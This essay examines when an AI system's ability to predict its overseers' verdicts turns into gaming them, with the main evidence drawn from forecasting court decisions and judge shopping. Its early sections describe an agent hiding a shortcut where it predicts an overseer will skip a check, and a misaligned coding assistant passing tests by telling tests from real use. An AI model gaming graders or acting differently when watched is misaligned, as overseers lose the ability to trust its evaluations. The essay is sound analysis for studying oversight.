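# When AI Systems Can Predict Their Overseers' Verdicts: Does Oversight Become Gameable?

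## When does predicting a verdict turn into gaming it?

AI systems write software, answer questions about medicine and law, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers cannot read all the output, so they rely on overseers. An overseer is a person or system that judges an AI system's work, and a verdict is the decision or score the overseer gives that work. Developers use the verdict as a stand-in for the qualities they want. For example, a company that has an overseer approve code wants code that runs and has no security holes, so the approval is useful only as long as approved code tends to have those qualities.

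Overseers come in several kinds. Human raters score a model's answers or pick the better of two. Because people are slow and expensive, developers also train reward models on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new answer. These reward models then score another model's outputs during training. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that grades work by written instructions. A monitor watches a system while it acts and flags or blocks steps that look dangerous. Outside evaluators, such as government institutes and independent testing firms, examine models that somebody else built. Any overseer whose verdicts a developer uses to train or test a model is also a grader.

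Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, say verdicts can be used to give feedback for training, screen out unsuitable systems, and support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. A wrong verdict in training changes the model itself, whereas one in a safety case changes only what people believe about the model.

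Both uses are at risk if the system can predict the verdict and aims at the verdict itself. Gaming a verdict means raising the chance of a good one without doing what it exists to reward. Predicting a verdict is not the same as gaming it, since anyone trying to meet a standard has to predict what will count as meeting it. Law has long faced this problem. Clients pay lawyers to predict how judges will rule, and legal philosophers disagree about whether such prediction reflects a cynical view of law or is what makes law work.

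### The bad man and the citizen who wants to comply

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes asked his audience to look at law as a "bad man" would. This man doesn't care about his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He wants to know what the Massachusetts or English courts are likely to do, and has no interest in theories about what law really is. Holmes agreed with him, and described law as the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you will pay damages if you break it, and a fine is no different from a tax of the same size.

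Holmes also noticed that a lawyer predicting a verdict keeps only the facts that could affect it. The lawyer leaves out that his client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because the court would decide the same way without it. But if a judge did favour white hats, the bad man would wear one to get a better verdict.

Holmes insisted that he was not being cynical. He thought the practice of law tends to make good citizens, and he used the bad man to separate legal questions from moral ones. Luban (1997) argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate even the conclusions he meant. That seems fair, but the bad man is useful here whether or not he provides a good basis for a theory of law. He cares only about the verdict, so we can ask what he does as he gets better at predicting it.

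The legal philosopher Lon Fuller disliked this way of defining law. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) listed "a prediction of the future incidence of state force" among what he called "definitional fiats". His own account starts from the people subject to law. In *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin*, Fuller (1965) wrote that law controls people by giving them general rules "by which they may themselves orient their behavior", and that it puts duties on the lawgiver as well as on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists the eight demands Fuller made of such rules: they should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act as the rules declare. Most of these demands make decisions easier to predict.

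Joseph Raz agreed with Fuller on this point, though they disagreed about a good deal else. He held that law "must be capable of guiding behaviour, however inefficiently" (quoted in *A Conversation on the Rule of Law*, 2025). Nobody can comply with a secret rule, or with one that the legislature passes after the act. So the good citizen needs to predict what courts will do about as much as the bad man does. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) discusses a model that correctly predicted 82 percent of the cases in one US Supreme Court term. Stiglitz names two practical benefits of such predictions. People who know what courts will do comply more, and they drop claims that would have failed.

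Fuller and Raz also argued that foreseeable rules respect people's dignity by treating them as agents who can plan their lives. It is unclear whether a language model has any claim to that kind of respect. The practical half of their argument applies easily to AI systems, because a model cannot learn a standard from scores that follow no pattern. Developers build prediction in from the start, since a reward model predicts human verdicts.

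Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife effective for good or bad purposes. (His revised account, in *The Law's Own Virtue* (2018), centres the rule of law on avoiding arbitrary government.) Predictability likewise helps both the citizen who wants to comply and the bad man who wants to get away with something. The difficulty is saying when the second use becomes possible.

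Fuller's last demand, that official action match the declared rule, suggests an answer. Suppose that judges always applied the rules as written and that the rules always captured their purpose. The bad man would then learn nothing from his forecast that others couldn't read in the statute book, and he would behave well, though for bad reasons. Forecasting gives him an extra advantage only where a decision does not serve the rule's purpose.

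Fuller borrowed an example of such a split from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had studied a federal agency. A notice in the agency's washroom forbade staff to use more than one paper towel. Everyone ignored it, including senior officials, but when an agent who had clashed with his superiors took a second towel in front of one of them, he got a reprimand. Fuller argued that a rule everyone ignores gives the boss extra power. An employee who could predict reprimands perfectly would have no reason to save towels. He would instead try to stay in favour with a supervisor who, as one agent told Blau, did not mind an hour's lunch "as long as you help him out".

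### Four conditions

Prediction turns into gaming when four things hold together:

1. The verdict is predictable.
2. Somewhere it departs from what it is meant to track.
3. The evaluated party can act on the difference.
4. It gains by doing so.

Departures can enter at two points. The standard itself may fail to serve its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible, so it may push things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. Or the standard may be fine but the overseer may fail to apply it, as with the towels. A fault that an overseer reliably fails to notice or penalise is a blind spot. An overseer who makes mistakes at random may well be a poor overseer, but those mistakes give no one anything in particular to aim at.

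The list doesn't require the evaluated party to reason about its judge for a verdict to count as predictable. Kovařík and colleagues argue that a system need only behave *as if* it were reasoning strategically. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode, so the engineers had done the forecasting for the cars. In other cases nobody forecasts anything. Some weeds have evolved to look like the crop they grow among, because farmers pulled up the ones that did not. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers wanted to keep replication rates low and checked them during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. The verdict only has to be regular enough for some process to exploit, whether that process is a plan, an engineer's design or a long run of selection. Whether current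 AI models form explicit beliefs about their graders is a separate, experimental question.

### The skipped check

A small example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose approval is worth 10 points to an agent. Honest work takes 4 points of effort and passes 90 percent of the time, since overseers sometimes reject good work, so it nets 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 points. Showy work takes only 1 point of effort. It looks finished but contains a shortcut, which the agent can hide in any one of five places. The overseer has a check for each place but skips one for lack of time. A shortcut passes 90 percent of the time if its check is skipped and 10 percent of the time otherwise, so an agent that guesses blindly which check will be skipped passes 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 percent of the time.

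| What the agent faces | Showy work passes | Showy work nets | Honest work nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check skipped, agent must guess which | 26% | 1.6 | 5 |
| One check skipped, agent can predict which | 90% | 8 | 5 |
| No check skipped | 10% | 0 | 5 |

An agent does honest work when it has to guess what the overseer will check, but switches to showy work when it can predict which check the overseer will skip, even though neither the overseer nor the agent's preferences have changed. If the overseer skips nothing, prediction does no harm, because the agent foresees that the shortcut will probably fail and so has a good reason not to take it.

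An imperfect forecast is enough. Showy work beats honest work once it passes more than 60 percent of the time, and with these numbers the agent reaches that rate if it correctly predicts the skipped check in a little more than 60 percent of cases.

The other two conditions can fail as well. If the agent doesn't learn which check the overseer skips until after it hands in the work, it has to guess where to put the shortcut and again nets 1.6. The gain shrinks if a later audit sometimes finds the shortcut and cancels the approval. Showy work then nets less than honest work once the audit catches more than one in three of the shortcuts that got through. The gain also shrinks if the agent, unlike Holmes's bad man, places some value on doing the job properly. If that is worth more than 3 to it, apart from any approval, it will do honest work even with a perfect forecast.

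Removing any one of the four is enough, at least in the example. Predictability is the most problematic one to remove, because honest work depends on it too. The 90 percent pass rate assumes that an honest agent knows what the overseer is looking for. If the overseer is so erratic or secretive that honest work passes only 40 percent of the time, honest work nets 0, which is worse than showy work with a blind guess. Fuller and Raz would have expected this. The agent ought to be able to foresee the standard, but that is different from knowing where the skipped check is. A remedy that hides the skipped check's location without making the standard less clear would be close to ideal.

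The overseer can't easily see the switch to showy work, because the approval rate is still 90 percent, as it was when the agent was honest. Kovařík and colleagues work through an example in which the lost information can be calculated. A company starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would rather produce insecure code. The company then runs the assistant through 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant produced insecure code at random on 1 percent of tasks, a clean record would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. But that calculation is only valid if the assistant behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A misaligned assistant that can tell a test from real use would pass all 1,000, just as an aligned one would, so the company's estimate would stay at 50 percent.

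### Three routes

An agent with a good forecast can use it in three ways.

An agent can game oversight by influencing who gives the verdict. Suppose five overseers each skip a different check, and only one of them would miss the agent's shortcut. The agent then needs to get its work in front of that overseer. Litigants do this when they file a case in the court where they expect to do best, which lawyers call forum shopping.

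An AI system can tailor its work to the tastes or blind spots of an evaluator it already knows. Examples include hiding the shortcut in a part the evaluator doesn't check, and Volkswagen's software. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones that boost their performance while running common benchmarks.

The remaining route is to select what is submitted, letting the predicted verdict decide which cases or pieces of work reach the evaluator at all. Stiglitz recounts that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., began naming its panels of judges earlier in a case. One of its judges, Harry Edwards, said that this "might lead some parties to settle their claims to avoid certain panels", and that the court was happy to have the smaller caseload. (Edwards did not accept that the make-up of a panel affects the result. The parties only had to think so.)

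Selection is the hardest of the three to call gaming. Stiglitz counts dropping hopeless claims among the benefits of prediction. But he also sees a drawback, which he illustrates with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in American schools. A model trained on earlier decisions would quite likely have predicted a loss. If litigants drop every case that such a model predicts they will lose, courts get fewer chances to discover their mistakes. An overseer that sees only the work it is likely to approve has the same problem.

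Selection also depends on how much effort each new attempt takes. A language model can write another draft in seconds, while litigants can't produce new lawsuits nearly as easily. Suppose that the agent in the example cannot control where its shortcut lands but can recognise a draft where it falls under the skipped check. It needs five drafts on average to get one. If each draft subtracts 1 from the payoff, the agent nets 9 − 5 = 4, slightly worse than honest work. If each draft subtracts only 0.5, it nets 6.5.

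Courts and AI developers try to prevent gaming by drawing the overseer by lot, using panels or rotating overseers, and keeping the overseers' identity or criteria secret. Each remedy should be judged by the kinds of gaming it prevents. A lottery, for instance, stops an agent from picking its overseer, but the agent can still tailor its work to pass if every overseer in the pool skips the same check.

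## How accurately can judges' decisions be predicted?

Litigants can only game a court they can predict, so the accuracy of predictions matters. Most of the evidence comes from the US Supreme Court, where the same nine justices sit together on nearly every case and cast public votes. Researchers usually try to predict whether the Court will affirm a lower court's ruling (leave it standing) or reverse it.

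The simplest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right. High accuracy means little when one outcome is much more common than the other. U.S. Supreme Court justices choose which cases to hear and tend to choose rulings they suspect are wrong, so the modern Court reverses more often than it affirms. Someone who guessed "reverse" every time would have been right in 73 percent of the cases from the term that began in October 2024. A forecaster has to beat this base rate to show skill.

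### Six facts against 83 experts

Ruger, Kim and colleagues, in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts for cases in the Supreme Court's 2002 term. The same four researchers also describe the comparison in a companion paper, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004). All predictions had to be final before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers.

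The model learned from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, what kind of party was appealing, what kind was opposing, whether the lower court's ruling leaned liberal or conservative, and whether the appealing party called a law or practice unconstitutional. The researchers used these facts to build decision trees, which are chains of simple questions that end in a predicted vote. For example, the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in divided cases predicted that she would vote to reverse if the lower court's ruling was liberal. It therefore predicted a vote to reverse in both of that term's cases on race in university admissions, which was right for the undergraduate programme but wrong for the law school.

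The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each forecast only cases in their own field and could read whatever they liked. They got 59 percent of their case forecasts right, compared with 75 percent for the model.

The experts and the model were about equally accurate on individual votes, at 68 and 67 percent. But a forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still name the wrong winner. The experts predicted fewer case outcomes correctly than the model did, largely because O'Connor often cast the deciding vote and they predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's.

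The model did not use statutes, precedents or the Court's stated reasons for past decisions. Most of the experts said that three of the six facts it did use (the court of origin and the identity of each party) hadn't mattered to their forecasts. The experts did better than the model on narrow questions of procedure. In one case about moving a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted that the justices would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues warn that a different term and different experts might have produced a different winner.

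### Two centuries of decisions

In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) set out to build a method that would keep working as justices came and went. They used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, to predict about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. For each term, they trained it only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes and 71.9 percent of justices' votes.

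"Always reverse" would be a poor baseline for this period, because the Court affirmed more often for most of its history. Katz and colleagues instead compared their model with a rule that guesses whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten years. The rule got 67.5 percent of cases and 66.2 percent of votes right. The model, which used two centuries of data and some 1,500 variables, beat it by less than three points on cases and almost six on votes. This comparison slightly favors the rule, because the researchers chose the ten-year window knowing in hindsight that it worked best. Under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, the model's performance dipped relative to both the ten-year rule and "always reverse".

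### Has the forecaster seen the answer?

A forecast is useful to a litigant only if it relies on information the litigant could have in time. Katz and colleagues included the time since oral argument among their model's inputs. This is informative because the Court's fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous. They argue that it is also fair, since anyone can track the time and update a forecast. Stiglitz regards it as a kind of leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the inputs. Who is right depends on what the forecast is for, since a plaintiff deciding whether to sue cannot wait for this information as a trader can.

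Leakage is harder to spot when the input is text. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, reported 79 percent accuracy on a sample in which the court had found violations in half the cases. Their model read the court's published judgments with the verdict removed. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions*, argue that such work isn't forecasting. A court writes up the facts after deciding the case, and may emphasize those that support its decision. A model can use that emphasis to predict the verdict, but the text doesn't exist yet when a litigant needs the forecast.

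Language models add another risk, because their training data or search results may reveal the decision. The most reliable safeguard is to publish the forecast before the decision. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a small test of this sort on *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police obtaining phone location data from Google for everyone near a bank robbery. Using the briefs and the argument transcript, three commercial legal AI tools all predicted a reversal. Press reports after the argument had suggested that the Court would side with the police, according to Feldman's *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (2026). The Court then ruled 6–3 that taking the records was a search under the Constitution, the direction the tools had predicted. However, this is only one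 case, and a rule of always predicting reversal would have given the same result.

### The 2024 term

Stiglitz took more care than most over leakage. The starting point was Llama 3.1, an open language model released before the 2024 term began. Stiglitz trained it further on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term, without mixing cases from the two periods. Cases within a term share a political mood and relations among the justices, so a model that trained on some of them would have an unfair advantage on the rest. The inputs were the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument, with no press commentary and no information about timing. (Other language models extracted the key features from these documents. If any of those models had already read about the outcomes, some leakage is still possible.)

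The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A simulation then draws all the votes 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counts how often the majority reverses. Stiglitz also retrained close versions of the older methods, so all the forecasters below were tested on the same term.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
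|---|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Six-fact method of Ruger and colleagues | 68% | 72% |
| Method of Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
| The same, using only facts known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model with oral argument | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | 81% | 76% |

Before oral argument, none of the statistical methods predicted case outcomes better than the rule "always reverse", including the large language model trained on fifteen years of briefs. Adding the argument transcripts raised that model's accuracy by 11 points. The gain varied a lot between justices. It was at least ten points for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and close to nothing for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Roberts had once looked at 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86 percent of the time. But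 a litigant who wants to use the forecast to choose a court, or to decide whether to appeal, needs it long before oral argument.

The human crowd comes from FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to predict the Court's decisions. They can read commentary and change their predictions until just before a decision, so the comparison with the model isn't quite even. Their 76 percent was also a little low for a crowd. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) found that crowd forecasts could get 80.8 percent of cases right in a simulation on past terms.

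The test term had only 56 cases, of which the Court reversed 41 and affirmed 15. The model's whole advantage over "always reverse" comes from the nine cases where it predicted "affirm", and it was right in seven of them. A forecaster with no real advantage would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time by luck. The model's lead over the human crowd is only three or four cases. Stiglitz acknowledges that the sample is small and is now publishing forecasts for the following term before the decisions come out.

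The F1 score gives a fuller picture than accuracy because ignoring the rarer outcome lowers it. It combines precision (how many of the predicted affirmances were real) with recall (how many of the real affirmances the model predicted). Averaged over both outcomes, the model's F1 score on cases was 0.73, compared with 0.42 for always predicting reversal. Even so, the model missed eight of the 15 affirmances, including five of the six unanimous ones. When it finds no strong signal in a case, it seems to default to reversal, the more common outcome.

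A forecaster is calibrated if the votes it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The model's probabilities for votes differed from the actual frequencies by about six points on average. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.17, where lower is better. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal, but that baseline is easy to beat, since giving every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal would score about 0.23. It matters more to a litigant that the model was right in every case where it was at least 75 percent confident, because a litigant can act on the confident predictions and ignore the others.

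### Learning the law or learning the judge

A model could predict a justice's vote by working out what the law requires or by knowing how the justice usually votes. Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tried to separate the two in *Predicting the Court*. They asked four leading language models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) to predict every argued case of the 2025 term. Some results looked impressive, but much of the models' success with individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological line-up rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

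This suggests that "always reverse" is too weak a baseline for votes. A better baseline would assume that each justice votes with his or her usual allies, but Stiglitz doesn't report one. Controversial cases often divide the justices along familiar lines, which makes them easier to predict, and the detailed results fit this pattern. The model predicted 89 percent of the 6–3 cases correctly but only 60 percent of the 7–2 cases. It was right about 90 percent of the decisions issued in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, and 67 percent of those issued from March to May.

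In *Thompson v. United States*, the model wrongly predicted that Alito and Thomas, who seldom side with criminal defendants, would uphold Thompson's conviction for making false statements to a bank regulator. Both voted to reverse because the statute covered only false statements, not misleading ones. Stiglitz suspects that the model had learned too much from their ideology and too little from their commitment to the wording of statutes.

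Justice Sonia Sotomayor told law students that the success of such models "shows we're way too predictable," the Washington Examiner reported in *Sonia Sotomayor Says AI Foreseeing Supreme Court Rulings* (2026). She worried that the justices might not be open enough to new ideas.

Predicting decisions from a judge's habits is disappointing for scholars who want to know whether AI can reason about law. It is more worrying for anyone trying to prevent gaming, because litigants can use the predictions to learn where a judge is likely to depart from the law.

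### What the judge's name adds

Lower courts offer a cleaner test because different judges hear similar cases. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors a judge may consider but doesn't say how to weigh them, so judges have a lot of freedom. Zambrano trained a separate model on each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and one general model on pooled rulings by many other judges. The best single-judge model reached an F1 score of 92.85 percent. The general model reached 82.63 percent, although it had 20 to 100 times as much data. The patterns a model learned from one judge's rulings did not carry over to other judges.

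The ten-point gap probably overstates what a parent's lawyer could gain. It compares the general model with the best specialists, and there is little data on each judge. One judge's 311 rulings come from only 154 cases, because each child gets a separate ruling. The children went to live with their mother in 67 percent of rulings, a high base rate that varies from 58 to 75 percent between the 13 judges. The objection about text written after the decision applies here too, because a language model extracted the facts of each case from the court's own ruling. But the general model had the same advantage, so this alone doesn't easily explain why the specialists did better.

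Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, found a smaller effect in a much larger sample: 112,312 civil cases before 2,394 judges in the US district courts, where federal lawsuits begin. These courts assign cases at random, and Mahari and Lera checked that the assignments really looked random. No judge should therefore attract unusually strong plaintiffs. Plaintiffs won about 25 percent of cases overall, but 38 percent of judges had win rates that differed from this by more than chance would easily explain. (About 10 percent would have looked unusual by luck alone, and differences between regions and periods account for some of the rest.)

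They then tried to predict outcomes from facts about the judge that should be irrelevant, such as party, workload and past win rate, together with the date and region of the case. They balanced the data so that guessing would be 50 percent accurate, and the models were 56 to 65 percent accurate, depending on the type of case. In civil rights cases, the judge's past win rate was the most useful feature, and judges who had often sided with plaintiffs kept doing so. For 6 to 8 percent of judges, the precedents they cited at the start of their careers alone predicted their later decisions better than chance.

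Lasting dispositions like these are the most predictable part of judging. Routine cases should also be easier to predict than novel ones. The Supreme Court hears the disputes that lower courts found hardest, so the 70 or 80 percent accuracy in predicting its decisions probably understates how predictable the law is as a whole. Mahari and Lera note that many jurists think at least 90 percent of cases are easy. But according to the National Law Review, there is usually less information about lower-court judges than about the justices. AI developers' graders can produce much more information than either, because a reward model can score as many answers as it is sent, while a justice casts about sixty votes a term.

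### Why a small edge is enough

Katz and colleagues point out that court decisions move share prices, so even slightly better predictions can make a lot of money. The parties to a case can profit from them too. Suppose a claim pays $1 million if it succeeds and costs $200,000 to bring. With the average 25 percent chance of winning, the plaintiff can expect to gain 0.25 × $1,000,000 − $200,000 = $50,000. The expected gain rises to $150,000 before a judge who sides with plaintiffs 35 percent of the time. If the judge does so only 15 percent of the time, the plaintiff can expect to lose $50,000 and would do better not to sue.

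A ten-point rise in the plaintiff's chance of winning triples the value of the claim, and a ten-point fall eliminates it. The plaintiff will probably lose even before the friendliest of the three judges, but can benefit from knowing the odds without knowing how the judge will rule. Accuracy is a poor guide to the forecast's value here. The plaintiff would pay to find the friendliest judge, even though guessing "the plaintiff loses" would be right only 65 percent of the time with that judge, compared with 75 percent with the average one.

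## What do litigants do once they can predict the judge?

A plaintiff who knows which judge is friendliest still has to get the case in front of that judge. Most US federal trial courts make this hard by assigning judges at random. But some courthouses assign cases to only one judge, so a plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there, a practice lawyers call judge shopping.

### Picking the judge by picking the courthouse

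More than half of the 94 federal districts have divisions, with courthouses in different towns. A plaintiff suing the federal government first chooses a district, and can generally use any district with some local connection to the dispute, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025). Next the plaintiff chooses a division. Until 1988 this usually had to be one where a defendant lived, but Congress repealed that rule, and many districts now accept a case in any division. The clerk then assigns a judge. Federal law lets each district set its own method. Some draw from all their judges, while others use only those who sit in the chosen division. In those districts, a plaintiff who chooses a division with only one judge knows before filing who will get the case. A defendant can object that the case belongs somewhere else, but the same judge rules on the objection.

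The American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates*, which accompanied a 2023 resolution against the practice, cites a count of 35 divisions where one judge heard more than half of the cases. Eleven of them were in Texas.

The state of Texas used such divisions heavily when it sued the Biden administration. It brought one immigration case in Victoria, where Judge Drew Tipton heard all the civil cases. A lawyer for the state told Tipton in court that it had filed there "because of our experience with you", according to Law&Crime's *The federal judiciary is trying to put a stop to 'judge shopping'*. The Justice Department asked the court to move the case, and lost. In its request, the department counted 28 suits that Texas had brought against the federal government in the state's federal courts. All were in seven divisions with few judges, and 18 were in divisions where Texas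 could be certain of the judge. None was in Austin, the state capital. Sneed reported for CNN that Tipton seemed at the hearing to blame the department for any impression of unfairness.

Private groups did the same in Amarillo, whose only federal judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, had publicly opposed abortion. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, an anti-abortion organisation from Tennessee, incorporated in Amarillo and then sued there over the abortion pill mifepristone. Kacsmaryk suspended the drug's approval nationwide in 2023. The Supreme Court put his order on hold and later dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of harm that entitles someone to sue.

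These cases seem to meet all four conditions for gaming. The plaintiffs could predict the judge and act on the prediction. The Supreme Court's later rulings are some evidence that the judges had departed from the law (it also overturned an order of Tipton's on immigration enforcement). And the plaintiffs could gain even from a ruling that didn't last, because an injunction can block a federal policy for months before a higher court lifts the injunction.

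Choosing the judge also makes it easier for plaintiffs to tailor the case to that judge. The Brennan Center, which campaigns against judge shopping, points out that plaintiffs who don't know their judge have a reason to make moderate arguments that many judges might accept.

The Justice Department has since taken up the practice. In KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026), New York Times reporter Mattathias Schwartz describes how the Trump administration brings cases to the Northern District of Texas, where nearly all of them go to O'Connor. In April 2026, the department asked O'Connor to enforce a subpoena against a Rhode Island hospital. He agreed the same day, before the hospital could respond, according to the legal commentary site Balls & Strikes.

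### Waco before and after July 2022

Patent owners went judge shopping for commercial reasons. Alan Albright joined the federal bench in 2018 as the only district judge in Waco, Texas, and openly invited patent owners to sue in his court. Patent suits in his district, the Western District of Texas, rose from 88 in 2018 to 978 in 2021, and 95 percent of the 2021 suits went to him, according to The Texas Lawbook. At one point he had nearly a quarter of all the patent cases in the country. Two senators, one from each party, complained to Chief Justice Roberts. On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered clerks to assign each new Waco patent case at random to one of twelve judges, including Albright.

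The order did not stop plaintiffs from suing in another district. In the neighbouring Eastern District of Texas, a plaintiff who files in Marshall, a town of fewer than 25,000 people, has a 90 percent chance of getting Judge Rodney Gilstrap. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* (2024) gives these counts of new patent cases:

| New patent cases | 2022 | Twelve months to mid-2024 |
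|---|---|---|
| Western District of Texas | over 800 | just over 400 |
| of which Albright | 688 | 123 |
| Eastern District of Texas | over 400 | over 900 |
| of which Gilstrap | over 300 | 645 |

The two districts together received about as many patent cases as before, roughly 1,200 in 2022 and 1,300 in the later period. The busiest judge had a little over half of them in 2022 and about half afterwards, but it was a different judge. (The 2022 figures include five months under the new order, so they understate Albright's peak.)

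Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that plaintiffs moved to the Eastern District because they wanted to know who would hear the case. Ricardo Bonilla, who defends companies against patent suits, compared the new system in the Western District to a "roulette wheel". Some plaintiffs might have gone east anyway, since the Eastern District was the country's top patent court in 2013, before a 2017 Supreme Court decision limited where patent owners can sue.

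Plaintiffs were slow to leave. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn't Materialize* (2023) found no mass departure in the first year, possibly because plaintiffs could still reach Albright. Random assignment among twelve judges should have given him about 8 percent of his district's new patent cases, but he got about 30 percent. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco's Patent Cases* (2024) explains that the district sent each new complaint to whichever judge had handled earlier cases with the same parties and patents, and that was usually Albright. In the second quarter of 2024 he still received 48 percent of Waco's patent filings.

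The district tightened its procedure for related cases in May 2024, and by the last quarter of that year Albright had 1 percent of the country's patent cases, according to RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright's Caseload in 2024*. Gilstrap had 17 percent in the second quarter. By April 2026, when Albright announced he would leave the bench, patent plaintiffs were flooding one of the nation's busiest courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026). Random assignment had worked in Waco, but mostly because plaintiffs moved to a court that didn't use it.

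### When judges compete for cases

Litigants can look for judges who already lean their way, but a judge who wants more cases can also change how he decides them. In *Forum Selling*, the law professors Klerman and Reilly argue that this is the main reason to worry about forum shopping. Some judges want more cases because of the prestige, the benefits to the local economy or their own re-election. Since plaintiffs choose the court, these judges have an incentive to favour plaintiffs.

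Only a few judges need to behave like this, because their courts will attract far more than their share of cases. According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Klerman and Reilly's examples include state courts that drew large numbers of class actions and the Eastern District of Texas in its earlier heyday, when its procedures had helped it attract about 28 percent of US patent suits.

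A single judge can affect the outcome of many cases when plaintiffs can choose who hears them. Suppose nine judges find for plaintiffs 25 percent of the time and a tenth does so 35 percent of the time. Plaintiffs win 26 percent of cases if a clerk assigns judges at random, but 35 percent if they can choose, because they all go to the tenth judge.

Litigants will also bring claims that would not have been worth their costs under the lottery. These extra cases take up the court's time, which harms other people. *Forum Crowding*, a study in the California Law Review, looks at civil rights plaintiffs and criminal defendants who happen to be in a court that forum shoppers have filled.

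Forum selling can make an overseer's blind spots worse over time, because an overseer who gains from being chosen has a reason to become lenient, even if nobody initially found anything to exploit.

### The policy of March 2024

In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge by filing in a particular division. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) announced that districts would assign judges at random from the whole district in civil suits that seek to block or compel state or federal action, whichever division the plaintiff had picked. The Conference's committee on case management reasoned that having a local judge matters less when the ruling could affect a whole state or the whole country.

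Within days it was clear that courts could ignore the policy. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) says only that districts "should apply" district-wide assignment, and acknowledges their legal discretion over it. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that nobody should see the policy "as impairing a court's authority or discretion". Three Republican senators wrote to chief judges to say that such decisions were for Congress.

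The guidance addresses one way around random assignment. A plaintiff could file a complaint seeking limited relief in a single-judge division, then ask for a nationwide injunction later. The Conference suggests that courts randomly reassign the case if the plaintiff adds such a request within 30 days, or before the case has progressed far.

The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo and Fort Worth, declined to change how it assigns cases. Chief Judge Godbey (2024) wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer that the law gives districts wide latitude, and that a jury trial would have to take place in the division where the plaintiff filed so that the parties could have a local jury. The jury argument is weak in the cases that the policy covers, since judges normally decide on injunctions without a jury.

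Districts in Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Virginia changed their rules, according to the Brennan Center. Bloomberg Law's *Boston Federal Court Will Randomly Assign Some National Cases* (2025) reports that Massachusetts followed in February 2025 for its two single-judge divisions. But plaintiffs who can choose between districts need only one that refuses to change, so voluntary guidance was unlikely to achieve much.

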